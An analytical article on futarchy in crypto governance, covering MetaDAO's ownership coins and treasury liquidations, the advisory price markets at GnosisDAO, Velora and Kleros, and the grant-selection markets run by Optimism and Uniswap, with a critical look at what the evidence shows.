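MetaDAO calls the token of a project on its platform an **ownership coin**. Each project has a legal entity, usually in the Marshall Islands, which owns the treasury, the brand and the code. The entity's operating agreement obliges its members to carry out whatever the decision markets approve, and only the markets can authorise new tokens. However, an ownership coin is not a share. It carries no automatic right to profits, and MetaDAO's documents say that holders have no explicit legal title and rely on the markets for protection. Pine Analytics adds in *The Bull Case for $META* that the team's legal duty to holders is generally weaker than it would be in an ordinary company in the team's home country, and depends on that country's relationship with the Marshall Islands. Pine is openly optimistic about META, which makes this caveat more credible.

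The sale lasts four days. Buyers commit as much USDC as they like, everyone pays the same price, and the project refunds whatever it doesn't accept. If commitments fall short of a stated minimum, all buyers get a full refund. Otherwise, buyers receive 10 million tokens between them. A fifth of the money and another 2.9 million tokens go into trading pools, and the rest of the money goes into the treasury.

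The team can draw a monthly budget of no more than one sixth of the minimum raise. A project with a minimum of $1.2 million could therefore spend up to $200,000 a month, and would need a proposal to spend more. Founders can also opt into a package of up to 12.9 million tokens. It unlocks in five parts as the token price rises from 2 to 32 times the sale price, but no sooner than 18 months after the sale.

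Anyone can propose that the project return its treasury to holders. The proposal goes live once supporters stake enough tokens, by default between 200,000 and 1.5 million. This is about 2% to 12% of the tokens that a standard sale allocates to buyers and trading pools, so at the upper end a small holder would need many others to stake with them.

Buyers have been keen, but the amounts they commit can overstate how much they want to invest. Rip Cars, a marketplace for collectible Hot Wheels, set a limit of $250,000 in July 2026 and attracted $31.9 million in commitments. Buyers who expect to receive only a small part of their order have good reason to commit far more than they want to invest. Commitments can also be mistaken for money raised. Galaxy reports that Umbra, a privacy project, "raised $155 million" in October 2025, but Pine puts the total for all six of that quarter's sales at $18.7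 million. The $155 million must refer to commitments, most of which Umbra returned.

MetaDAO chooses which projects may use this platform. In March 2026 it opened a second one, now called Backable, where nobody vetted the teams. By early October only 12 of Backable's 95 fundraisings had reached their goals, raising about $728,000 in total. MetaDAO has since removed one project from the site and stopped calling Backable permissionless, according to Solana Compass.

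Investor protection suits token-price futarchy because traders can often check the answer with simple arithmetic. Suppose a project has 10 million tokens and $10 million in cash, but its token trades at 80 cents. If the treasury spends $4 million buying back 5 million tokens at that price, it has $6 million left for the remaining 5 million tokens, or $1.20 each. A trader doesn't need to understand the project's software to see that this is a gain. Pine found that traders nearly always approve buybacks when a token trades below the value of the project's assets. They usually reject offers to buy tokens from the treasury below the market price. One-off expenses such as security audits pass easily, and so do changes to a team's monthly budget. Pine doesn't give an overall pass rate, which would mostly reflect how many proposals of each kind people made.

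### Returning the money

mtnCapital, the first project to use the platform, was also one of the first to close. The investment fund raised about $5.2 million in April 2025 and let its markets choose the investments. Traders rejected every proposed investment, approved only buybacks of the fund's own token, and eventually voted through the markets to dissolve the fund and distribute what was left. Galaxy treats this as a success for the structure, because holders recovered their money without needing the team's consent. It is much less encouraging as a test of whether markets can choose investments. A fund that never invests costs more than holding cash directly, and nobody knows how the rejected investments would have performed.

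The liquidation of Ranger Finance, a trading service, was much more bitter. Ranger raised $8 million in January 2026, but its token soon fell below the sale price of 80 cents. Some holders wanted to spend $2 million from the treasury on buybacks. SolanaFloor reported that others condemned this as "exit liquidity" for disappointed buyers. On 3 March holders proposed liquidating the treasury. They accused the team of misstating its 2025 revenue to attract investors and argued that most users were using the service only to collect free tokens.

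The proposal passed after three days of trading, and $5.04 million, or 63% of what the sale had raised, came out of the treasury and the trading pool for distribution to holders. In May, Ranger's co-founder Barrett Williams announced that the company was closing and that some staff and suppliers would not be fully paid. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* reports that Williams blamed the liquidation for upsetting the company's budget, and also blamed a delay in the original fundraising and a hack of Drift, a trading protocol Ranger worked with.

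Defenders of ownership coins cited the liquidation as proof that the protection works. Critics told SolanaFloor that it let uninformed traders force a wasteful result. The measure of success explains much of the disagreement. Traders only had to judge whether a token was worth more with the cash paid out than with the team still spending it. They didn't have to establish whether anyone had lied about revenue, or consider the unpaid staff unless their leaving would affect the token's value. A court dealing with an insolvent company would have had to consider both the revenue claims and the unpaid staff.

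The best-documented liquidation is that of Zinc, a privacy project whose original token was ZKFG. It took three attempts, described in Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* (2026). Traders approved the first proposal in June 2026, but nobody could carry it out because it had no arrangement for holding the buyout money, its terms for transferring the intellectual property were unclear, and its on-chain instructions were invalid. Another party then made a revised proposal, which Zinc opposed. Traders could judge whether a buyout would raise the token's value, but the markets did not ensure that the proposal was drafted properly.

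The third version came from a group that held about 65% of the circulating tokens, working with Zinc's founder. It offered every holder 15 cents per token and would transfer the intellectual property to Zinc's operator once the money was in place. The group had a week to put the money into a shared account, or the deal would lapse. Holders could redeem 3 million to 3.9 million tokens, which would cost $450,000 to $585,000, but the treasury held only about $217,000 in cash. The pass market closed at 16.14 cents and the fail market at 15.45 cents, a gap of about 4.5%. Total trading volume was $647,450, more than the largest possible payout.

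Solana Compass presents these prices as a market judgement that the buyout would add value. But the pass price was above the 15 cents on offer, so someone who bought pass tokens at the closing price and redeemed them would have lost about 7%. Only people who already held ZKFG on 25 May were due a small gift of Zinc's new token, so the gift can't explain what buyers in June were willing to pay. Some traders may have hoped for a further distribution of unclaimed money, and others may have bought pass tokens to help the deal get approved. The published figures don't show why the price was higher, but a pass price above the known payout is a poor forecast of what holders would receive.

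### Who uses it, and how often

Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 decisions in nine DAOs by March 2025 and found that the average proposal since May 2024 had attracted 246 trades of about $219 each, or roughly $54,000 in total. Trading has since been very uneven. Pine puts the volume for all proposals at $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $3.6 million in the fourth, almost a quarter of which came from the rejected sale to DBA and Variant.

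MetaDAO's documents now list 96 proposals for 14 organisations. If that total is up to date and comparable with Galaxy's, the platform went from about four decisions a month in its first 16 months to fewer than two a month afterwards, even though many more projects joined. The budget rules may explain the drop, because a team with a monthly allowance can go a long time without needing a market decision.

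Most organisations that already had another form of governance have tried futarchy and then gone back to their old system. Jito, Marinade and Sanctum, three of the larger Solana DAOs, completed their first decisions on MetaDAO in the months after the 2024 American election. Jito and Drift also kept pages on Realms, an ordinary token-voting service that Blockworks described as more popular than MetaDAO. Galaxy found that few people took part where a DAO ran futarchy alongside its old voting system. By November 2026 MetaDAO's documents listed three outside users. Jito had used a market to decide whether to switch on a fee, Flash had used one to decide whether to pay revenue to people who staked its token, and only Sanctum ran all its governance through markets. Ore, which according to Galaxy had committed to doing the same in early 2025, was not listed.

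Sanctum is therefore the best example of an established organisation that stayed. Its first four decisions attracted 1,648 distinct traders, although Galaxy warns that many may have been hoping to qualify for free tokens. Sanctum was still using the markets regularly in 2026. In August traders approved a final distribution of 15 million tokens to stakers, according to Solana Compass' *Sanctum's CLOUD-7 Passes on MetaDAO, Triggering 15M Token Final ASR Distribution* (2026). In September they approved destroying 259 million tokens, about a quarter of the supply.

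Proph3t once told Blockworks that MetaDAO could become the default way to govern projects on Solana within six to 18 months, but admitted underestimating how hard futarchy is to learn. Galaxy doesn't expect many older DAOs to convert to ownership coins, because they would have to rebuild their legal and financial structure from scratch. Growth has come instead from new projects that accept futarchy as a condition of raising money. A MetaDAO team member counted 26 such companies in 2026 by late October, with $46 million raised.

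MetaDAO's income depends on this too, since it earns fees when people trade the new tokens. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* reports that MetaDAO's protocol revenue fell from $2.52 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026, a drop of almost 80%. In July, MetaDAO's public dashboard showed about $1.25 million in the treasury, enough for roughly five months at its maximum budget of $240,000 a month, although traders could approve another sale of META to raise more.

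The closest imitator, Umia, aims to bring the same model to Ethereum and to Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. Like MetaDAO, it combines a locked treasury, a monthly allowance and binding decision markets. Its legal framework comes from MetaLeX, the firm that helped design MetaDAO's. Umia sets aside about half of its own token's supply for backers, the team, service providers and a performance reserve, whereas MetaDAO's founders received 6.25% of the tokens in circulation at launch. Umia planned to launch in mid-2026 but had not announced a completed fundraising by late July.

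### Were the decisions any good?

Three years of binding decisions do not show whether the markets choose well because, as with Bob Dole's nomination, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. If a proposal passes and the token later falls, it might have fallen further without the proposal.

Even a price move at the moment of decision is weak evidence of the decision's effect. META rose more than 16% as the proposed sale to DBA and Variant failed, but relief at avoiding a bad deal may not explain the rise. Traders could see the pass and fail prices throughout the window. If rejection was nearly certain by the end, the ordinary price should already have been close to the fail price, and the official result should have moved it little. The Defiant attributes part of the rise to Umbra's very popular sale three days earlier.

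The projects' performance isn't a good test either, because it depends on MetaDAO's choice of projects and on conditions in the crypto market at least as much as on anything traders decided afterwards. In early 2026 Pine calculated that someone who had put equal amounts into all nine sales to date would have been up 194%. The entire gain came from three tokens, while five had fallen and one was roughly flat.

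Rejected ideas that later return in another form offer slightly better evidence. The rejection of one share sale led to a better one within weeks. The launch platform reflects less well on the traders, who rejected one version and then approved another that became MetaDAO's main source of income. They may have been right both times if the first plan was worse, but otherwise they delayed the organisation's most valuable product.

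The markets' record is strongest in rejecting proposals to buy tokens cheaply or empty a treasury. In August 2026 someone staked enough tokens to propose taking about $1.5 million from Umbra, and the market rejected it, though not by an enormous margin. Such decisions protect holders, but a competent board would probably have made them too. The markets have made far fewer decisions on which informed people would reasonably disagree, such as mtnCapital's investments, and nobody can check whether those were right.

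MetaDAO has also produced little evidence about setting ordinary parameters. The decision on Jito's fee switch comes close, but it was a yes-or-no choice about a large source of revenue. Galaxy says the system is for major strategic and financial choices, and founders are free to handle routine matters themselves.

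## Advisory markets beside a token vote

Three years before MetaDAO launched, GnosisDAO announced that it would govern itself by futarchy. Its members would still vote on every proposal, but they would first see how traders expected it to affect the price of GNO, the DAO's token. Velora and Kleros later adopted versions of this idea, and Kleros also let the market block certain proposals.

### GnosisDAO's first attempt

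Gnosis planned to put 150,000 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) and 8 million GNO under the DAO's control. According to CoinDesk's *New GnosisDao Bets on 'Futarchy,' a Prediction-Market Governance Model* (2020), Gnosis set aside 1,000 ETH and 20,000 GNO for the DAO's markets, less than 1% of either holding. Voters could ignore the market prices. Martin Köppelmann, Gnosis's chief executive, said, "We are not going all in on futarchy on day 1."

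These markets worked differently from MetaDAO's. For each vote, as Tally explained in its newsletter at the time, Gnosis opened two markets on whether the proposal would pass, one priced in GNO and the other in a dollar-pegged token. The spread between the two sets of odds indicated the expected effect on GNO's price. Suppose GNO trades at $100. A token that pays one dollar if the proposal passes costs 60 cents, and a token that pays one GNO if it passes costs 0.62 GNO. Traders are then valuing GNO after approval at

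$100 × 0.62 / 0.60 = $103.33.

The same calculation for rejection gives $100 × 0.38 / 0.40 = $95, so the estimated effect of approval is $8.33 per token. But small errors in the odds change this estimate a lot. If the price in the GNO market were 0.61 instead of 0.62, the estimate would halve to $4.17.

Gnosis required every proposal to go through its markets, called *Gnosis Impact*. Within three months, members were voting on GIP-5, which would remove that requirement until somebody fixed the tool. According to *Governance Update* (2021), a weekly digest of DAO votes, supporters argued that the tool had known flaws and needlessly obstructed proposals. Under Gnosis' current rules, a vote passes if it attracts at least 75,000 GNO in favour and more votes for than against, regardless of market prices.

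Some members wanted better markets. An early forum post, *Conditional Markets for GIP Proposals*, suggested betting on a statistic tied to each proposal, such as a new trading protocol's volume three months after launch. Gnosis already had an audited version of Hanson's market scoring rule but no convenient interface for it, so the first traders would have had to operate the programs directly. The post also suggested rewarding correct forecasts with extra GNO, but acknowledged that someone could collect the reward by betting on both sides.

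In 2021 members did approve jrag.eth's *GIP-9*, which allocated 120,000 GNO over a year to reward people who funded prediction markets. That was six times the GNO in the original allocation, but it was meant to promote Gnosis's market software in general, and the markets did not have to concern the DAO's own decisions.

### The 2026 pilot

GnosisDAO returned to the idea in February 2026 with GIP-145, which passed by 117,290 GNO to 6. The proposer, kas.eth, is Kelvin Santos, chief executive of Futarchy Labs, which runs conditional markets at Futarchy.fi and has Robin Hanson as its chief scientist. Members lent the pilot $100,000 in GNO and ETH for nine months to fund its markets, and Futarchy Labs charged no fee. This fits Hanson's view that those who want a market's advice should pay for its liquidity, which he gives in *Futarchy Liquidity Details* on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

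A panel on Snapshot, the website where many DAOs hold their votes, shows the current pass price, the fail price and the percentage gap between them. If a market has enough liquidity, Futarchy Labs can also calculate five-day averages and issue a recommendation when the gap exceeds 1%. GNO's total market value in late June was about $280 million, according to Google Finance's *GNO / USD*, so a 1% gap represented about $2.8 million, more than traders would expect most routine spending decisions to add or destroy.

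kas.eth set out three tests of success. The markets should produce sensible signals, which Futarchy Labs would check against GNO's price in the 24 hours after each decision. Members should find the signals useful or at least thought-provoking. And each market should attract significant activity, for example more than 10 users and $20,000 in trades. GNO's ordinary trading volume was about $3.2 million a day in June, so the volume target was modest.

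Futarchy Labs promised a full report near the end of the pilot, which was due to finish in mid-November. In early December, neither the report nor the markets' estimates and trading volumes for the year's proposals were easy to find, so it is unclear whether the pilot met any of its tests.

The voting record suggests that the markets had few chances to be useful, since a forecast is unlikely to change anybody's mind when nearly all voters already agree. DefiLlama lists six numbered proposals that opened after GIP-145 passed and closed by late August. In five of them, at least 96% of votes were in favour, though two of those five fell well short of the 75,000 GNO quorum.

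The exception was GIP-150 in May, which would have let holders exchange their tokens for a share of the treasury. As yyctrader reported in *Gnosis Treasury Redemption Vote Swings as Whale Counters Cofounder*, the treasury held about $170 per eligible token while GNO traded near $132. If approval had closed half of that gap, GNO would have risen by 14%, so the proposal would probably have passed under token-price futarchy. In the token vote, it had about 65% support partway through but ended with 72% against.

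Opponents argued that the exchange would take money from Gnosis's payment service and blockchain, which have real users. An advisory market lets voters weigh that against the token price, but it also lets large holders protect an organisation they run. Gnosis co-founder Stefan George voted against the exchange. In June the founding team co-wrote a new redemption offer, GIP-151, worth about $110 per token against a market price near $100, according to Thorn, Owens and Pinakiewicz in *Weekly Top Stories*. It passed with 97.5% of the vote.

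### Velora and Kleros

Velora, a service that finds good routes for token trades, had approved a similar pilot in October 2025. Its *PIP-72* lent $50,000 for six months to markets run with Futarchy Labs. Delegates wanted a clearer definition of success than the draft gave, so Futarchy Labs supplied one. Each market should have at least 10 traders and $5,000 in volume, with higher targets of 40 traders and $25,000. At least one decision should visibly reflect the market's estimate.

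Many delegates doubted that the token price was a good enough measure, since most proposals would barely affect it. Futarchy Labs replied that a market on revenue or user numbers has to settle on a fixed date, usually within a year, whereas a token price can reflect what traders expect long afterwards. It acknowledged that uncontroversial proposals might produce no recommendation. Velora's token holders approved the pilot with 51.4% in favour, 10.2% against and 38.4% abstaining. Polkadot, a much larger blockchain network, has also paid for market signals to inform its voters. Its *Treasury Proposal* drew 96.9% support and released about 94,000 DOT tokens.

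Kleros runs a kind of online court in which holders of its token, PNK, act as jurors. In 2025 it adopted *KIP-76*, which gives traders a veto over proposals to increase the supply of PNK. Such a proposal needs both a majority of token votes and a pass price at least as high as the fail price. If someone tries to carry out a proposal that failed the market test, anyone can challenge it through Kleros's dispute process. The rule resembles Hanson's market veto over bills, but applies only to the issue that token holders worry about most.

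| | GnosisDAO, 2026 | Velora | Kleros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | $100,000 for the whole pilot | $50,000 for the whole pilot | At least $100,000 for each proposal |
| Averaging period | Five days | Seven days | Last 24 hours of the vote |
| Rule | Recommendation if the gap exceeds 1% | "For" at +1% or more, "against" at −1% or less | Pass price must at least equal fail price |
| Effect | Voters may ignore it | Voters may ignore it | Can block new PNK |

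In November 2025, Kleros's rule applied to a contentious proposal, *KIP-81* (2025). The Kleros Cooperative, the legal entity that develops the software, asked the DAO to create 100 million PNK and sell them to it at the market price. One critic calculated that the Cooperative would get 100 million PNK for $2.9 million, while an ordinary buyer who spent $3.5 million at once would get only 45 million, because such a large order would drive up the price. The Cooperative answered that a sensible buyer would spread the purchases over time.

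The market opened late because a software bug delayed its funding, and organisers had to restart the vote. Early in the new vote, the pass price was 1.6% below the fail price. According to the discussion at Kleros, Futarchy Labs urged critics to keep it there by selling pass tokens and urged supporters to buy them. Traders who follow this advice may be trying to win the vote as well as forecast the price.

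A day and a half into the vote, the gap was −2%, but traders in a separate market priced the chance of approval above 70%. The proposal could not pass with a negative gap, so they apparently expected the gap to reverse before the deadline. Futarchy Labs thought either the markets were inefficient or people expected someone to manipulate prices in the final 24 hours. Futarchy Labs proposed in Kleros' *KIP-84* to average over the last seven days instead, and later agreed to five.

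One holder objected that the real problem was the low trading volume of $46,000, and that a longer average would only change how long a manipulator had to keep the price distorted. Futarchy Labs replied that a longer window makes a false price more expensive to maintain. Both points have some merit. With the minimum liquidity split evenly between the two pools, about $250 of purchases would raise the pass price by 2%. Holding it there for five days is expensive only if other people notice and trade against it.

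The Kleros Cooperative's proposal lost the token vote 49.7% to 50.3%, so it would have failed regardless of the final prices. The market may have influenced such a close result. A Kleros representative told Velora's delegates that some voters had cited a negative estimate as their reason for rejecting an earlier proposal. This is modest evidence that advisory prices can affect votes, though it comes from someone who helped write Velora's proposal.

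Kleros holders can also make the market's advice binding on their own votes, without committing anyone else, by delegating to futarchist.eth. *Introducing a New Kleros Delegate* promises that the delegate will vote for any proposal with a positive gap and against any with a negative one, using prices from the last 48 hours of the vote. Its operators at first cast the votes by hand, but they aim to automate the process.

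### Checking the estimate after 24 hours

Futarchy Labs mainly tests accuracy at GnosisDAO by comparing the five-day averages of the pass price, the fail price and the ordinary GNO price with GNO's average price in the 24 hours after the decision. If a proposal passes, the test shows whether buyers of pass tokens paid roughly the right price. It would expose a large error, such as a pass price 20% above GNO's price a day later in a calm market.

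The check says much less about the gap between the two prices, which is what voters need to know. Nobody can observe GNO's price under the option not chosen, and the ordinary price already reflects part of the expected effect before the result is known. If traders put the chance of approval at *q*, then approval should move the ordinary price by

(1 − *q*) × (pass price − fail price).

If a proposal has a 97% chance of passing and an estimated effect of 1% on GNO's price, approval should raise the price by 0.03%, or about three cents at June's price of $106. Even with a 50% chance of passing, the expected rise is only 0.5%. If GNO typically moves by 3% a day for unrelated reasons, a perfectly accurate estimate would predict the direction of the next day's move only about 57% of the time. Futarchy Labs would need about 144 such decisions to distinguish the average effect from noise with reasonable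 confidence. At the rate GnosisDAO voted in 2026, that would take around 12 years.

The actual comparison is noisier still, because it covers more than one day. For GIP-145, the five-day averages ran from 1 to 6 February and the vote ended on 14 February, so the midpoint of the averaging period was about 11 days before the midpoint of the 24-hour check. If daily moves are 3% and independent, a typical move over 11 days is about 10%.

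A general fall in crypto prices also makes whichever conditional price is lower look more accurate. In the week that GnosisDAO approved GIP-151, ETH fell by 7.6%, according to Thorn and colleagues. Suppose a proposal's pass price averages $101 and its fail price $100, the proposal passes, and GNO then falls to $94 with the rest of the market. The fail price is closer to the result, even if approval added 1% to GNO's price. Measuring GNO against ETH would remove some of this noise, but not the effect of other news about Gnosis.

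Futarchy Labs made much the same argument to Velora's delegates. The lending organisation MakerDAO changed its name to Sky in 2024, and its token lost about 20% in ten days. Many people blamed the new name, but Futarchy Labs pointed out that nobody could tell whether it had caused the fall. Yet the company's accuracy check relies on the ordinary price after the decision, which also can't show what the decision caused.

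The check is most informative when the expected effect is large and the result stays uncertain until the end. Suppose traders had valued GNO at $151 if GIP-150 passed and $130 if it failed, and thought both outcomes equally likely. The ordinary price would have been $140.50, and rejection should have cut it by 7.5%, enough to stand out on most days. Even then, the rejection itself might not have caused the whole fall, because a vote can also reveal things about an organisation that traders did not know.

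## Grants awarded by predicted results: Optimism and Uniswap

A market on a statistic has one advantage over GnosisDAO's token-price markets, because anyone can compare its forecast with the result once the settlement date arrives. In 2025 two blockchain organisations, Optimism and the Uniswap Foundation, used such markets to choose grant recipients. Butter built the software for both.

### One market for each applicant

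Butter calls its design a Conditional Funding Market. An organisation chooses a statistic and a budget, and each applicant gets a separate market. Traders forecast the statistic by buying UP and DOWN tokens, and when trading closes, the applicants with the highest forecasts receive the money. In an example from the Uniswap Foundation, five teams compete for two grants, and traders forecast growth of $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million. The teams with the $40 million and $50 million forecasts win. Their markets stay open until the final figure is available and traders can collect their payouts, while the other three close.

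MetaDAO opens a pass market and a fail market for each proposal, but Butter opens only the equivalent of the pass market. Its traders forecast how an applicant will do with the grant, but not how it would do without one. Suppose one project would grow by $40 million with a grant and $39 million without, while another would grow by $20 million with a grant and $5 million without. Butter would fund the first project, where the grant adds $1 million, and reject the second, where it would add $15 million. A participant in the first trial made a similar complaint on Optimism's forum, that the contest favoured mature, well-known projects that may have needed the grant least.

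### Optimism's contest

Optimism is a network built on top of Ethereum, and the Superchain is the family of networks that use its software, including Base. In the first half of 2025, Optimism's stated aim was to increase total value locked (TVL) across the Superchain. A committee called the Grants Council normally decides which projects receive money for this.

Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025) describes a contest in which traders and the council each chose five projects from the same list of 22. Each chosen project would receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. A project chosen by both would receive only one grant, which left the council with money for projects further down its ranking. Traders forecast how much each project's Superchain TVL would increase over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June if it received a grant. To smooth out daily swings, Optimism used seven-day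 averages of figures from the data service DefiLlama.

Traders used play money. Everyone received at least 50 tokens, and people with a record in Optimism's governance received more. In a real-money market, people who are more confident can risk more of their own money, and Optimism hoped that reputation could substitute for this. It consulted Hanson on the design. The best forecasters would share 10,000 OP in prizes.

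Free tokens and real prizes attracted many fake accounts. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters who made 5,898 trades, or about 14 each. Almost 89% of them had never taken part in Optimism's governance. These newcomers did roughly as well as the insiders, judging by Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025). The profits it lists imply that 23 of the 30 prize winners, including the top three, started with the basic 50 tokens.

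The rankings came from average prices over the final 24 hours of trading, which ended at noon on 20 March. The table shows the traders' top ten, along with QiDAO, which also received a grant.

| Project | Forecast growth in TVL | Traders' rank | Council's rank | Source of grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 | Market |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 | Market |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 | Market |
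| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | Below 10 | Market |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | Below 10 | Market |
| Silo | $41.2 million | 6 | 8 | Council |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 | Council |
| Reservoir Protocol | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 | Council |
| Sushiswap | $37.7 million | 9 | Below 10 | None |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 | Council |
| QiDAO | Below $37.4 million | Below 10 | 7 | Council |

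Seven projects appear in both top tens. Two random selections of ten from 22 would share four or five on average, so the traders and the council agreed somewhat more than they would have by chance.

### $239 million forecast, $31 million realised

The forecasts for the five winners add up to about $239 million. According to a comment under Optimism's findings, their actual growth was about $31 million. Optimism puts the overestimate at roughly $200 million and blames the play money, because nobody lost real money by forecasting too high. It also mentions the starting price as a possible cause.

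The starting price probably explains most of the error. Every market opened with a forecast of $50 million, so without any trades, the forecasts for any five projects would have totaled $250 million. The final total for the winners was within 5% of that. Apart from Rocket Pool, the winners were the projects whose forecasts traders had lowered least.

Two features of the contest made bad prices hard to correct. According to one participant, traders had a fixed number of tokens for each project and could not move them to the market they thought was most mispriced. The published prices also imply that UP tokens paid out on a range from zero to $100 million, so no forecast could be negative. A project equally likely to gain or lose $10 million has expected growth of zero, but its UP token would be worth 5 cents, which implies growth of $5 million.

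Traders also had reasons to distort prices. A project's team could win 100,000 OP by raising its own forecast, while the top prize for accuracy was 3,000 OP. Some participants complained that teams could easily coordinate to support themselves, and Optimism accepts that such trading may have distorted the results. One person, who had only 100 tokens when others had up to 500, noticed that selling would change the top five and hesitated to do it. Another trader, who had bet only on lower TVL, was confused to see a 46% loss on the leaderboard a few days into the measurement period, when no project had yet reached its forecast. The loss appeared because the leaderboard was still using closing market prices instead of actual TVL.

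If traders had overestimated every project by the same amount, the ranking would still have been right and the same projects would have received grants. The forecast for Rocket Pool was a more serious failure because traders ranked it first and its Superchain TVL stayed at zero throughout. Rocket Pool issues rETH, a token that represents ether deposited to help run Ethereum. Its plans would have increased the amount of rETH on the Superchain, but the contest measured deposits in Rocket Pool itself. Anyone who spotted this could have bought DOWN tokens for about 41 cents and received a full play dollar for each, a profit of 144%. Too few people did so to move Rocket Pool out of first place. The council ranked it second, so expert reviewers missed the problem too.

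### The traders against the council

Optimism compared the traders' top five with the council's original top five. Both included Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so the difference comes from the other three projects on each list. The traders' projects gained about $32.5 million more TVL than the council's. If that figure and the estimate of $31 million for the winners are both right, the council's five projects together lost TVL slightly.

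Nearly all of the lead came from Balancer & Beets, which grew strongly on Base. The council had ranked it sixth with 16 points, one point behind Reservoir in fifth. Five projects chosen at random from the 22 would include Balancer & Beets 23% of the time, so its selection is weak evidence of skill. Optimism also reports that the traders picked the two projects whose TVL grew most. If this means the top two of all 22, it is stronger evidence, because five random picks would include both only about 4% of the time. But the traders also picked the worst performer among the projects that either side selected.

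Optimism suggests that traders may be more willing than a committee to back risky projects with a large potential gain. That may be true, but three projects on each side are too few to show it. The evidence better supports Optimism's more cautious conclusion that the traders' choices were no worse than the council's.

A council member objected in the comments that even this comparison was unfair. The council is usually good at finding projects and examining their detailed plans for spending a grant. This time, the member said, it received little more than "names on a spreadsheet", including two projects that apparently could not gain any TVL under the contest's definition. The member left some voting slots blank, and thought the council was a poor control group and random selection would have been a better one.

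The Optimism Foundation replied that the council had been free to run the process however it liked. The Foundation had advised it to collect applications as usual, because the Foundation wanted to compare a well-informed committee with a less informed crowd. It agreed that negotiating terms and working closely with applicants are strengths of a council. If this account is right, the council was responsible for its own lack of information, but the result is still weak evidence of how the traders would compare with a council doing its normal job.

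### Did the grants increase TVL?

A project that grows after receiving a grant might have grown anyway. In a follow-up added to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* (2025), the Foundation tried to separate the growth caused by grants from the growth that would have happened without them. It used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and below a cutoff.

Here the cutoff fell between Polynomial, which came fifth with an average UP price of 0.41237, and Silo, which came sixth with 0.41201. The difference is about $36,000 of forecast growth, far too little to suggest that traders thought Polynomial was the better project. If projects close to the cutoff are otherwise similar, luck determined which of them got the money, and a sudden difference in their later TVL is probably an effect of the grant.

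The Foundation collected daily TVL figures for all 22 projects from 20 December 2024 to 18 June 2025, or 8,514 observations. It counted the grant as starting when the money arrived, about two weeks after the selection, because recipients first had to pass identity checks. In the simpler analysis, receiving a grant was associated with higher TVL three months later, and the difference was statistically significant. When the Foundation accounted for each project's TVL trend before the grant, the estimated effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

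Suppose, for example, that one project has been gaining $2 million a month since December, while another has been flat. The first receives a grant and gains another $6 million over the next three months. Comparing the two projects without accounting for the earlier trend would attribute all $6 million to the grant. But the first project would have gained the same amount if its trend had simply continued, so a comparison that accounts for the trend would attribute none of the gain to the grant.

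The result is what one would expect if traders simply recognised which projects were already growing. That was a good way to forecast under Butter's rule, because traders did not have to estimate what the grant would add.

However, the analysis is too weak to show that the grants did nothing. The many observations come from only 22 projects, and a project's TVL usually changes little from one day to the next. Only Polynomial and Silo were right next to the cutoff. The analysis treated Silo as having no grant, but the council gave 100,000 OP each to Silo and four other projects in that group. Comparing two projects with equal grants could easily show no difference even if both grants worked.

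Other rewards also make the results harder to interpret. The Foundation's SuperStacks campaign and several networks' own programmes were paying people to deposit money during the same months, and the comparison between the traders and the council did not adjust for this. Optimism did adjust for such overlaps when it assessed the council's ordinary grants that season, crediting each grant with between 1% and 50% of the growth measured, for a total of $65.3 million. GFX Labs, a governance firm, called those figures unusable. One recipient, Bedrock, received no OP until 29 May, but the analysis measured its growth from 20 March. It also divided that growth by Bedrock's full grant of 235,000 OP when only 94,000 had arrived. Correcting the amount alone would raise the growth per OP from $5.43 to $13.59.

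### Uniswap's trial with real money

Optimism hoped to learn from a second trial that avoided the weaknesses of play money. The Uniswap Foundation supports Uniswap, a large token exchange, and Unichain, a Superchain network built for it. The foundation set aside $900,000 for services that lend tokens on Unichain, plus $100,000 to subsidise trading. The first market would award $100,000, and a second would award two grants of $400,000 each.

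The first market ran from 7 to 11 July 2025 (Geer, 2025, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*). The candidates were Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus. Traders deposited USDC and would receive payouts according to TVL on 10 August. *Apply Now* (Abolfathi, 2025), an earlier announcement, gave a measurement period of three months, but the Foundation shortened this to 30 days.

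Morpho won. Schreder (2025), in *Builder Update #34*, reports that 29 forecasters traded just over $70,000, or about $2,400 each. Using real money solved the problem of thousands of fake accounts, but it left very few people to make the decision. Schreder also mentions problems with insider participation and says the forecasts were complex to make.

The Foundation had asked each applicant to estimate its TVL with and without the grant. The table shows the answers from Morpho and Euler, then the largest lending service on Unichain. The forecasts are for average TVL over the 30 days to 10 August.

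| | Morpho | Euler |
|---|---|---|
| TVL when it applied | $128 million | About $184 million |
| Own forecast with the grant | $185 million | $230 million |
| Own forecast without the grant | $150 million | $188 million |
| Growth it credited to the grant | $35 million | $42 million |

Euler's figures are higher in every row. Before trading closed, Kanv told forecasters in *Unichain growth CFM 1* that Euler had already reached $230 million, but they still chose Morpho.

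One possible reason is confusion about the question. Geer says the service with the highest forecast TVL would win, but in the Foundation's guide the question is how much each team would increase TVL. According to the applications, Morpho expected to end $57 million above its starting level and Euler $46 million above. The traders may also have thought that some of Euler's new deposits would soon leave. The Foundation's summaries give a final figure only for Morpho, so they do not show whether Euler would have been the better choice.

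The traders also had good reason to distrust both teams' estimates. In its application, Euler said it aimed for $50 to $100 of TVL per dollar spent on rewards, so a $100,000 grant would bring in $5 million to $10 million. But it credited the grant with $42 million in the same application.

### What Morpho's figures mean

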